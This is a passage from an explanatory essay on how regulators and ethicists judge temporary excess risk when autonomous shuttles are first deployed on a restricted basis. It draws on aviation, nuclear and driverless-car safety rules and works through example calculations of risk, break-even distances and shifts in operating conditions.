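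The choice of factor can decide whether the operator must pay for a safety measure. Suppose an attendant at the busiest crossing would prevent 0.2 shuttle injuries a year, and an official valuation puts the average injury, deaths included, at £100,000. The benefit is then £20,000 a year. The operator would have to pay up to £40,000 a year with a factor of two, and up to £200,000 with a factor of ten. If the attendant costs £60,000 a year, the operator can decline under the first reading of the law but not the second. ONR accepts such calculations only as support for a reasoned argument.

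In a familiar industry, an operator can usually satisfy the duty by adopting established good practice. ONR considers such practice less helpful for novel systems, where it is only a starting point and the operator has to compare the options from first principles, beginning with the safest.

For a restricted deployment, those options include the restrictions themselves. A reviewer could ask why the town needs twenty shuttles when it could start with ten. If the operator needs a million kilometres of evidence either way, halving the fleet halves the yearly risk to each resident but doubles the length of the period, so the total excess harm is unchanged. Lower speeds, more simulation or a month with attendants aboard could reduce the total excess harm as well as the yearly risk, so the operator will find it harder to justify refusing them.

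### How long a faulty airliner may keep flying

Aviation regulators use the limits on total and peak risk to set repair deadlines. When engineers find a dangerous defect in an airliner already in service, the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type or let them fly while airlines repair them. EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, a collection of rules and guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes a method for deciding how long the repairs may take.

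EASA's target for large aeroplanes is no more than one catastrophe caused by the aircraft itself in 10 million flying hours. If an aircraft spent a tenth of its life at ten times that risk, its average risk over its life would roughly double, which EASA thought might not be in the public interest. It chose to let unforeseen defects add a third to the risk built into the design, so three quarters of the target covers the design and the remaining quarter is an allowance for defects.

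The rest is arithmetic:

1. An aircraft that flies 60,000 hours at the target rate has a 0.006 chance of catastrophe over its life.
2. A quarter of this, 0.0015, is the allowance for defects.
3. EASA expects about ten such defects in an aircraft's life, so each may use 0.00015.
4. Dividing 0.00015 by the hourly risk that the defect adds gives the number of hours the aircraft may fly before repair.

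| Catastrophes the defect adds per flying hour | Average hours before repair | At 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 150 | 3 weeks |

This formula would allow an aircraft to fly for 15 hours with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour. EASA rejects this because passengers on those few flights would face a "quite unacceptable level of risk". It ends its table at 2 in a million per hour, twenty times the target. A defect at that limit is twice as likely to destroy the aircraft as all other causes together, including pilot error and weather. An aircraft with a higher risk is grounded, except for specially authorised flights to bring it home empty.

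An airline or manufacturer must also attribute all the risk to the aircraft that may have the defect, and may not make the figures look better by including aircraft known to be free of it. The expected number of catastrophes across the affected fleet during the repairs must stay below 0.1. At 0.00015 expected catastrophes per aircraft, a fleet of about 670 reaches this limit, so larger fleets need faster repairs.

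The calculation comes only after the regulator and manufacturer have looked for ways to reduce the risk immediately, such as inspections, crew drills or route restrictions. The resulting time is a maximum, and EASA does not want it used to delay a repair that could be made sooner without great expense or disruption.

The American approach caps the total risk for the whole fleet. In March 2025, the FAA released for comment a draft of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* that would replace the 2011 version, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a parts makers' trade association. The draft's formula gives the expected number of deaths by multiplying how often the fault is likely to occur in the fleet by the chance that it causes an accident, the share of people on board who would die, and the number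 on board.

| Guideline while repairs are under way | Level in the draft |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths across the fleet | 3 |
| The same, when the repairs are to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | 1 |
| Individual risk that calls for considering urgent action | 1 in a million per flying hour |
| Individual risk at which passenger service should stop | 1 in 100,000 per flying hour |

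For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA replaces the three-death limit with a limit of 0.02 accidents, weighting each accident by the share of occupants who would die. Otherwise, a fault in a small aircraft could cause many more crashes than one in a large aircraft before reaching the limit.

The two methods can give quite different results. A fleet might have 300 aircraft, each carrying 150 people and flying 3,000 hours a year, with a defect that adds one unsurvivable crash per 10 million hours. EASA's table allows six months for repairs. The FAA's limit of three deaths equals 0.02 crashes, which this fleet would reach in under three months. EASA's limit allows a large fleet more total risk because each aircraft has its own allowance, up to the cap of 0.1. However, if a crash would kill everyone on board, EASA stops flights at a fifth of the hourly risk at which the FAA would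 stop passenger service.

The FAA also looks for people whose risk is above average. If one part of the fleet flies in more dangerous conditions, the FAA uses that part's risk as the individual risk for the whole assessment. If dangerous conditions arise only on some flights, the FAA counts them when at least ten future flights are likely to meet them. This threshold excludes far-fetched combinations of conditions, but keeps dangers that passengers are likely to face from being hidden in an average.

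These figures are guidelines. The FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the draft policy statement that accompanies the handbook, makes the calculation one factor among several. A review board decides and may depart from the figures.

### Reactors with equipment out of service

In the United States, each nuclear plant's operating rules state how long it may run with a given piece of safety equipment out of service before the operators must shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Regulatory Guide 1.177, revised January 2021) covers plant owners' requests to change these time limits.

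The method calculates the excess-harm integral for a single outage. An engineer subtracts the normal yearly rate of core damage from the rate with the equipment out of service, then multiplies the difference by the length of the outage. The guide's usual benchmark for each outage is an added probability below 1 in a million for core damage and below 1 in 10 million for a large early release of radioactivity.

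In an invented example, a nuclear plant normally has a core-damage rate of 2 in 100,000 a year, which rises to 10 in 100,000 while one emergency generator is under repair. At the higher rate, the repair would add a one-in-a-million chance of core damage in about four and a half days. If losing the generator raised the rate by ten times as much, the repair could take only about eleven hours before adding the same risk.

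For permanent changes to a plant, Regulatory Guide 1.174 classifies an increase in the core-damage rate of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. Increases of up to 1 in 100,000 a year can be acceptable if the plant's total rate is low. In either case, the NRC also requires several independent layers of protection, safety margins and continued monitoring, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

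British nuclear inspectors are more suspicious of arguments from time. They call these "time at risk" arguments, and ONR generally won't accept one that rests only on the shortness of the period. Its guidance covers three situations:

- During maintenance or an emergency, staff may have to disconnect a safety system. The operator must monitor the plant and check that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the operator must reduce it as quickly as reasonably practicable.
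- The owner of an ageing plant may argue that an upgrade is not worthwhile for the few years left. ONR may agree if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, and the risk stays below the unacceptable region.
- Dismantling an old plant can increase the risk for a while in order to remove a hazard permanently. The operator has to compare this increase with the risk of doing nothing, consider alternatives, and keep the increase as small and as short as possible.

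Restricted deployment looks most like dismantling an old nuclear store, because in both cases people accept a temporary rise in risk for the sake of something better afterwards. But the case for starting deployment is weaker, unless the existing service is causing harm that the shuttles would prevent. The nuclear store is dangerous even if everyone leaves it alone, and it may get worse, while a town that declines the shuttles keeps its present buses and their present risk.

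### Doubt about the estimate

All these limits apply to a calculated risk, and the calculation may be wrong. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, the FAA used its method to assess the fault in the flight controls. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the method projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the following decades if nobody fixed the fault. These figures looked precise even though they relied on subjective judgements in place of data. The FAA relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing prepared a repair, and a second aircraft crashed in March 2019, less than five months after the first.

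Congress ordered a review of the method, and the National Academies found that the FAA's guidance compared only a single best estimate with each limit. The committee wanted the FAA to calculate a range of uncertainty as well. If the whole range lies on one side of the limit, the decision is clear. If the range crosses the limit, the committee suggested collecting more data or relying more on backups and safety margins. It also found no written guidance on adding up the risks when one type of aircraft has several faults at once.

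The shuttles' possible injury rates fall on both sides of a peak limit of twenty times the baseline. In the earlier example, they had a 90% chance of a rate of 0.05 injuries per million km and a 10% chance of a rate of 3.55. The expected rate, 0.4, is four times the baseline, but 3.55 is more than thirty-five times the baseline. Whether the shuttles pass depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to the bad case.

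Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), argue for counting the doubt as part of the risk. An assessor claims that the probability of an accident on one demand, such as a flight, is at most q_L, and has confidence p that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the assessor is sure only that the probability is no higher than some much larger number q_H. The probability of an accident on the next demand is then at most

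p × q_L + (1 − p) × q_H

A safety argument might claim a risk of one in a billion with 99% confidence, when the risk could be as high as one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The 1% chance of a mistake then adds a risk of one in 100,000, while the claimed risk adds only about one in a billion. A cautious person should therefore assume a risk about ten thousand times the claimed figure. Lowering the claim to one in a trillion, with the same confidence, would change almost nothing.

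Accident-free operation lowers the bound slowly. With 80% confidence in a claim of one in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 demands without an accident to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

If the assessor of the shuttles can't justify 3.55 as the worst case and has to allow for 20 injuries per million km, the formula gives

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.045

An individual's risk of death rises from 8 to 41 in a million a year. Halving the claimed rate of 0.05 would reduce this by about 1%, while halving the 10% doubt would nearly halve it. An operator with money for one more study should therefore use it to look for mistakes in the safety case.

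Bishop and colleagues also recommend a fallback claim that holds if the main one fails. Say the shuttles have a conventionally engineered speed limiter and emergency brake, and the assessor is 90% sure that these would keep the rate to 1 injury per million km even if the main safety argument were wrong. Only the last 1% of the probability then sits at 20:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.335

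This brings the individual risk back to about 7 in a million without improving the neural network. But the fallback has to be independent, so the brake can't rely on the same camera.

A rule to stop at the first injury reduces the risk of later ones. With the original worst case of 3.55, running the shuttles for a year regardless of what happens causes 0.3 excess injuries on average. If the operator instead withdraws them for good at the first injury and human drivers take over, the expected excess falls to about 0.05, because bad shuttles can't go on to hurt a second person. The peak limit and the fallback still have to protect the first person, because the rule takes effect only after an injury.

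The formula's weak point is the choice of p and q_H. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. In their templates, Bloomfield and colleagues account for this doubt by subtracting an amount from the confidence in a claim for unanswered defeaters, but they describe the method of calculating that amount as "very much a research topic". In most safety cases, reviewers will have to judge the doubt in words rather than numbers.

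### What carries over to machine learning

The structure of the aviation rules can transfer almost unchanged. Suppose EASA's method is applied to the shuttles, with the human baseline of 0.1 injuries per million km as the target, and each shuttle drives 50,000 km a year for ten years. At the target rate, one shuttle would cause 0.05 injuries in its life. A quarter of that, 0.0125, is the allowance for periods of higher risk. Running at 0.4 injuries per million km, which is 0.3 above the target, uses up the allowance in about 42,000 km, or ten months. If the operator has to save nine tenths of the allowance for later trouble, as an airline would, the shuttles can run at that rate for only one month.

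By this standard, a first year at four times the baseline is too long, even though the individual risk is far below the British limit. The town could shorten the period, lower the speed or require a better shuttle. It could also give a service with twenty vehicles a larger allowance than an airliner type, but it would have to defend that choice.

EASA's ban on dilution is useful too. If a company divided the expected harm among all the residents of a city, most of whom never meet its vehicles, the individual risk would look tiny, just as a defect looks harmless when an airline averages its risk over aircraft that don't have it.

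The comparison with machine-learning systems fails at the starting point. An airliner with a defect met a demanding safety standard before it entered service. Engineers usually know which part is at fault, can estimate how often it will fail, and have a repair in mind, so the higher risk has a known cause and a foreseeable end. Engineers also understand a reactor well enough to calculate how much a missing generator raises the risk.

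A newly trained network may have no identified fault to repair. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) discuss ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise in cars when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or a trained network isn't good enough. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also have to argue that few unknown triggers remain, but the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. Developers don't know they have some of the uncertainty, and Burton and McDermid conclude that resolving it takes measures from outside the system.

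The extra risk of a new machine-learning system may not be temporary. An airline's extra risk ends when a mechanic fits the new part, but the system's ends only if the evidence turns out well or the developers manage to improve the system, and neither is certain on the first day. ONR's condition for ageing plants suggests that the restricted period needs a fixed end date, after which the shuttles stop unless the operator has shown that their risk has fallen.

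## Whether later benefits can justify early harm

In their first year, the town's shuttles would injure 0.3 more people on average than human drivers. People who favour an early start often accept a figure like this and argue that what the makers learn now will later prevent more injuries than the early start causes. Kalra (2017) described the same argument for cars in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, testimony to the US Congress. A regulator might allow cars on the road before they are as safe as the average human driver if early use improves them so fast that they become safer than human drivers sooner and save more lives in the long run.

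### The premises

The argument depends on four factual claims:

1. Early operation produces knowledge about the system.
2. Nobody can get that knowledge more safely.
3. The knowledge leads to a safer system, or to a better decision about whether to keep it.
4. The harm prevented later exceeds the harm done early.

It also depends on a moral claim, that it is fair to put the early risk on the people who bear it.

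The first claim is the easiest to defend. When a human driver makes a mistake, usually only that driver learns from it, while a developer can send the lesson to every car in a software update. Kalra cites Google's test fleet, which went from one disengagement every 600 miles at the end of 2014 to one every 2,800 miles a year later. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety, but the software was evidently changing with experience.

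The second claim is weaker, because developers have safer ways to learn. In shadow mode, the software runs in a car that a person is driving. It chooses actions but doesn't carry them out, and the developer compares its choices with the driver's. A large fleet can collect this evidence in weeks without adding to anyone's risk. Kalra warns that the method still needs validating and that a developer without cars already on the road can't use it. Shadow mode also can't show how other people would have reacted to the software's choices. The town could still run the shuttle software this way on its existing buses for six months first. It would then have reason to put people at risk only to learn what shadow mode couldn't show.

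The third and fourth claims are forecasts, and safety forecasts can be badly wrong. In 1977 the US road-safety regulator expected airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year. According to Kalra, they were saving 2,000 to 3,000 a year three decades later. That was at most a third of the forecast, partly because more people had started wearing seat belts.

### The break-even distance

The fourth claim can be turned into a distance. Let H be the excess harm of the early period, g the number of injuries the mature system prevents per million kilometres, and p the chance that it ever gets that good. If the operator withdraws a system that fails to improve, the early harm is repaid on average after

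D = H / (p × g)

million kilometres of mature operation. For the shuttles, H is 0.3. If their mature rate is 0.05 injuries per million km, which is 0.05 below the human baseline, and success is certain, D is 6 million km. If success has only a 50% chance, D is 12 million km. Twenty shuttles would need twelve years to drive that far, and two hundred would need about fourteen months.

The argument is therefore strongest when a small fleet produces the evidence and a large one uses it. It also relies heavily on withdrawing unsuccessful shuttles. Suppose they stayed in service at 0.15 injuries per million km, 0.05 above the baseline. With even odds of success and failure, the expected gain per kilometre would be zero, so no amount of later driving would be expected to offset the early harm.

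Also, only benefits that would not have come without early operation should count in its favor. If three more years of simulation would produce the same mature shuttle, the benefit of starting now is three extra years of using it. In that time, twenty shuttles would prevent 0.15 injuries, half as many as the early start caused, while two hundred would prevent 1.5.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, ask how far to discount future benefits because they come later and may not come at all. The factor p accounts for the chance that they never come. If each later injury also counted 3% less for every year of delay, the twelve years would lengthen to about fifteen.

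An early start can also put the later benefits at risk. RAND warned in 2016 that public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry. Suppose a mature fleet would prevent one injury a year, and there is a 10% chance that an early crash delays it by five years. The possible delay adds 0.5 expected injuries, more than the 0.3 that the early shuttles cause directly.

### What a result has to change

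Evidence from a trial period can prevent later injuries only if somebody acts on it. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better a decision turns out, on average, when people see the evidence before making it. A trial period is justified only if some possible result would change a later decision, and if the expected benefit of that change outweighs the risk of the trial.

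Suppose the town has to decide whether to run the shuttles for 20 million km. As before, there is a 90% chance that they are good and cause 0.05 injuries per million km, and a 10% chance that they are bad and cause 3.55. Without a trial, the expected rate is 0.4, four times the baseline, so the town should decline. It then avoids any injuries from the shuttles but also gets none of their benefits.

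With a one-year trial, the town can wait for the result:

- There is an 86% chance of a year without injuries. The expected rate then falls to 0.062, which is 0.038 below the baseline, and running the shuttles for 20 million km prevents 0.77 injuries.
- There is a 14% chance that the shuttles injure someone. The town then returns to human drivers, and the later saving is zero.

The average saving is 0.86 × 0.77, or 0.66 injuries, compared with 0.3 excess injuries from the trial. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if the town plans at least 9 million km of later service. If the town also ends the trial at the first injury, the trial causes only 0.05 excess injuries, and 1.5 million km of later service is enough.

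An assessor who is already sure that the rate is 0.4 would expect the trial to cause 0.3 injuries and change nothing. For this assessor, the trial could be worthwhile only if it helped engineers correct the shuttles' known weakness, which they might be able to do in a workshop instead.

If the company will expand whatever happens, its shuttles will cause six more injuries on average over 20 million km than human drivers would, whether or not it starts with a trial year.

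### RAND's forecast of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by caution comes from a model that Kalra and Groves describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (RAND, 2017). Users choose how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how travel and the safety of ordinary cars change. The model then calculates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars.

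Kalra and Groves compared allowing autonomous vehicles on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined.

| | Early start | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
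| Nearly perfect, about 90% better | By 2035 | At launch |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths than introducing autonomous vehicles early. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years.

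Very little of this benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer at launch. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars drove 1% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent 37 deaths a year. The rest of the 1.1 million depends on the cars improving and becoming more common. Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict either, and its users enter both as assumptions.

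The early policy also starts with cars that are already safer than the baseline. On average, they reduce deaths from the first mile, so there are no extra early deaths for later benefits to offset. The comparison is between saving fewer lives now and more later, so it doesn't support starting with a system that is worse than human drivers. With a worse starting point, the model could still show a large saving in lives by 2070 if the first fleet were small enough and improvement fast enough. But that saving would depend entirely on the assumed improvement, and the early deaths would occur whether or not the improvement did.

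Events since 2017 have followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo runs a taxi service instead of selling cars. In an earlier update, it reported driving over 4 million miles a week, about one in every 14,000 miles that Americans drive. Adoption on that scale is weak evidence about whether driverless cars will account for 80% of travel by 2060.

Safety improved with much less driving than the model's supporters might have expected. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In 2017 the RAND researchers thought that waiting could do as well as starting early only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's cars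 have improved that way, at least in five metropolitan areas and on the kinds of road compared, which exclude freeways.

This weakens the case for releasing mediocre cars widely so that they can learn. It doesn't show that Waymo could have learned everything in private, because it operated on public roads throughout. If other developers can do the same, a strict safety threshold would reduce learning less than RAND assumed. It would still lead to more deaths if it delayed the spread of cars that are already good.

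### Positive trust balance

The RAND model assumes that the cars' safety at launch is known. Koopman and Wagner point this out in their proposal for a "positive trust balance", which covers the case where the developer doesn't know how safe the cars are. A regulator couldn't have confirmed a 10% reduction in deaths before launch because that would have required too many miles of driving.

Engineers call it a positive risk balance when a new vehicle is no more dangerous than a human driver. Since a developer can't prove this before launch, Koopman and Wagner would accept a start with less certainty if four things are in place:

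- The developer has done as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable, and the results support an expectation that the vehicle is safe enough.
- Engineers have followed established safety standards, including for the ordinary software around the machine learning.
- The developer tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case, and responds to near misses as well as crashes.
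- The company has an open safety culture, so that staff report problems and managers act on them.

Koopman and Wagner illustrate the uncertainty with a generous test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 50 different kinds of such events, the developer will miss about 18 of them, which together will occur about once every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten of these occurrences kills somebody, they alone will cause a death every 54 million miles, or 1.7 times the human rate, and a developer who tested conscientiously could have no warning of it.

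Field feedback helps only if warnings come before deaths. In this example, nine in ten of the rare events cause no death, so a developer who investigates every near miss has a good chance of correcting some of the causes before anyone dies. Koopman and Wagner reject waiting for several fatal crashes to establish a trend. They also reject the idea that standards can be low before launch because later updates will fix the faults.

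Their proposal is stricter than the argument for accepting a higher risk at first, because it requires the expected risk to be acceptable from the first day. If acceptable means no worse than the baseline, the shuttles fail this test, because their expected rate is 0.4 and the baseline is 0.1. The town would first have to reduce the chance that they are bad from 10% to about 1.4%. The remaining doubt would then be tolerable, as long as the operator kept collecting evidence and acted on it.

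Koopman and Wagner don't specify how much confidence a developer may give up at launch in exchange for a given amount of monitoring afterwards, and an outsider can't easily check a company's safety culture. A regulator could make the developer's promise enforceable by writing the indicators and the responses to them into the permit. Otherwise, the public has to trust the company to keep a promise that becomes expensive just when it matters.

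### Who bears the early risk

The break-even calculation adds up everyone's injuries, so it can balance even when one group suffers the harm and another gets the benefit. If the company uses what it learns from the town to run two hundred shuttles elsewhere, it offsets the 0.3 excess injuries within about seven months, but the benefit goes to people in other places. The town's own twenty shuttles would need six years to offset those injuries for its residents.

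Passengers choose to ride and get a journey in return, but people on the crossings are exposed to the risk without choosing it, and the benefits may go to passengers, later users and the company's investors. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, which they consider ethically controversial. They cite the 2018 death in Tempe as a reason to worry about hurried development, since at the human death rate a death would not have been expected until much later. They also cite a German government ethics commission that ruled out such a transfer in 2017, holding that licensing an automated vehicle is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving.

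Kalra compares new driverless cars with teenage drivers, whom society lets drive under restrictions because they need practice to become good drivers. The comparison is useful, but Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that teenagers are a small share of drivers and mature within a few years, and that more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. A driverless fleet with a teenager's judgement could make up a large share of traffic and is not guaranteed to mature.

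Kalra also suggests that a lower level of safety may be acceptable for early demonstrations in controlled environments than for general sale. A small project limits the total harm, but not necessarily the risk to someone who crosses its route every day.

The people who estimate the benefits may also gain from an early start. A developer earns revenue sooner, may get ahead of its rivals, and usually supplies the figures for p and g. Doubling p halves the break-even distance, so even slightly optimistic figures can make early deployment look much easier to justify. Independent estimates and disclosure of interests both help. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

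### Conditions for experimenting on the public

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a treatment on some patients for the benefit of others, and they normally need each patient's informed consent. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that this rule doesn't work for technologies released into society. Nobody can identify everyone a self-driving shuttle might hit. Even if somebody could, requiring consent would give each of those people a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. And the information a reasonable person would want before agreeing often doesn't exist yet, because the experiment is meant to produce it.

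Van de Poel went back to the principles behind consent. He sorted the rules in three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code and the Helsinki Declaration, by the moral principle each rule serves, and rewrote them as sixteen conditions for technology.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment; containment of risks; deliberate, gradual growth; flexibility, without locking society into the technology; no damage to society's resilience |
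| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; influence for the subjects over how the experiment runs; a way for them to withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people kept out, given extra protection or given particular benefits; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

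The first condition is the second premise of the argument for an early start, and the requirement to be willing to stop resembles the test for the value of information. Van de Poel deliberately leaves out a calculation of benefits against risks, because it requires fairly accurate figures that researchers usually lack for an experimental technology. He asks only whether it is reasonable to expect social benefits. This better reflects what people know at the start, but it is a weak test on its own, since the maker of almost any new product can meet it. Calculating a break-even distance is useful even with uncertain inputs, because the developer has to state how much success it is counting on.

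Van de Poel proposes a form of collective consent in place of individual consent. The town council could approve the shuttles after a public hearing. Because a majority might then sacrifice a minority, he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice. For the shuttles, withdrawal is the hardest to satisfy. A passenger can take the bus, but a child whose only way to school crosses the route can't opt out. The operator could keep the shuttles off that part of the route during school hours or provide a guarded crossing. Compensation would also shift some of the early burden to the company, but it can't undo a death, so it doesn't make a fatal risk fair by itself.

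Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. A council still has to decide how many imperfectly met conditions are too many.

### Why fewer deaths may not be enough

Koopman goes further and argues that a system can reduce total deaths and still be unacceptable. He imagines a country where every car is autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses the example to argue that people care about who dies and how, as well as how many.

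In a milder case, risk shifts from car occupants to pedestrians. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and about 7,500 of them are pedestrians. If robotaxis eliminated all other deaths but tripled those of pedestrians, the total would fall to about 22,500. But about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year, many of them perhaps too poor to ride in robotaxis.

Koopman would therefore set several limits and require a vehicle to meet every one, so that a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. His limits include:

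- no more total harm than comparable human-driven vehicles cause;
- no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users;
- skill at avoiding crashes that others start;
- no driving that could cost a human driver their licence;
- no increase in the harm from transport as a whole.

The last limit covers harm that a per-mile rate leaves out. If deaths per mile fall by 10% but cheap rides lead people to travel 15% further by car, total deaths rise by 3.5%.

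Koopman's case is partly a prediction about how the public will react, and an angry public can be wrong. But the German commission's objection to offsetting one person's life against another's doesn't depend on public reaction, and the law has a similar principle. Koopman and Widen note that a court doesn't excuse a driver who kills someone by running a red light, even if the driver has saved other people.

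The stricter limits don't necessarily rule out good systems. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists than its human benchmark, so its lower total doesn't come from shifting harm onto either group. Averages this broad can still hide narrower problems, such as trouble with stopped school buses, so an operator has to look for those separately.

### The deaths that waiting causes

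Supporters of early deployment reply that today's roads also expose people to risks they never agreed to, such as being killed by a drunk driver, and that the victims get nothing in return. In the discussion of its model, RAND quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road-safety regulator, who asked in 2016 how many lives would be lost while waiting for perfect cars. If a regulator delays a system that would have prevented deaths, some people die who would otherwise have lived, though nobody can identify them.

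This reply is strong when the system is already safer than the baseline. Holding it back until it is perfect then does harm that is hard to defend, and Koopman agrees that regulators shouldn't insist on perfection once a vehicle meets all the limits. When the system is still worse than the baseline, waiting does no harm at first, because human drivers are safer. But if a year's delay at the start pushes back the whole programme by a year, society loses a year of the reduction in harm that the mature fleet would bring.

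The town could use this to judge the six months of shadow testing. Suppose the testing would reduce the chance of bad shuttles from 10% to 1.4% and cut the expected excess in the first year from 0.3 injuries to zero. If the company eventually runs two hundred good shuttles, a half-year delay adds 0.25 injuries, so waiting is slightly better. If it eventually runs a thousand, the delay adds 1.25 injuries, so starting immediately does less harm in total. The extra 0.3 injuries would still fall on the town, while most of the people spared would live elsewhere. A council that agreed to start at once would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as guarded crossings at the company's expense.

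## Whether evidence carries over to wider use or a changed system

The town's shuttles start on quiet streets, by day, with an attendant aboard. These limits keep the early harm small, but they also keep the shuttles away from the situations most likely to expose their faults. The easier the first domain, the less a clean record there shows about the next one. This is the main weakness of restricted deployment, whose whole purpose is to justify wider use.

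A company can also exploit the weakness. In Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, the self-driving car expert Bryant Walker Smith says that if he wanted a better-looking record, he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and his real testing elsewhere.

Death rates for human drivers also vary by place. Koopman (2023) reports that American death rates in 2019 differed between states by a factor of 3.4. Rural roads had 1.65 deaths per 100 million miles, and urban roads had 0.86. A fleet that moves from urban to rural roads therefore needs a new human baseline as well as new evidence about its own software.

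### The same mix of situations

The confidence horizon applies only if future trips resemble past ones. More exactly, Bishop and colleagues assume that mishaps on different trips are independent and have the same probability. Trips don't have to be alike for this to hold. A wet trip can be much more dangerous than a dry one, provided that wet trips turn up at random and in the same proportion before and after the prediction. If the proportion changes, so does the average rate, even though the vehicle is the same:

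average rate = Σ (share of distance in a condition × rate in that condition)

In an invented example, the shuttles drive 500,000 km in their first summer and the same distance in the following winter.

| | Injuries per million km | Share of summer distance | Share of winter distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, wet roads | 2 | 2% | 30% |
| All other conditions | 0.05 | 98% | 70% |
| Average injuries per million km | | 0.089 | 0.635 |

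In summer the shuttles' injury rate is slightly below the human baseline of 0.1, and they have a 96% chance of injuring nobody. In winter their injury rate is seven times as high. Human drivers also have a higher injury rate on dark, wet roads, but the operator has no reason to think that it is seven times as high.

The summer record could not have ruled this out. Half a million kilometres without an injury put the summer rate below 6 injuries per million km, with 95% confidence. If all that risk came from dark, wet roads, which made up only 2% of the distance, the rate on those roads could be as high as 300. In winter they make up 30% of the distance, so the average could be 90. The upper bound is 15 times higher because the share of dark, wet roads is 15 times higher. In general, the bound can grow by the same factor as the share of any one condition. If the new domain includes a condition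 that never occurred in the old one, the old record gives no bound at all.

An operator can measure how far the mix of situations has shifted. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares the mix in a set of tests with the mix that a vehicle will meet in service. One of its measures, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each situation's shares in the two mixes. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For the shuttles' summer and winter, it is (0.28 + 0.28) / 2, or 0.28.

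Nobody knows the future mix exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a range. Suppose the operator has logged the conditions of 100 winter trips by ordinary buses, and 30 were dark and wet. Before seeing the log, the operator thought the share of dark, wet trips was between 10% and 50%, and gave that opinion as much weight as ten logged trips. The estimated share is then between 31/110 and 35/110, or 28% to 32%, and the distance is between 0.26 and 0.30. A wide range would be a reason to log more trips.

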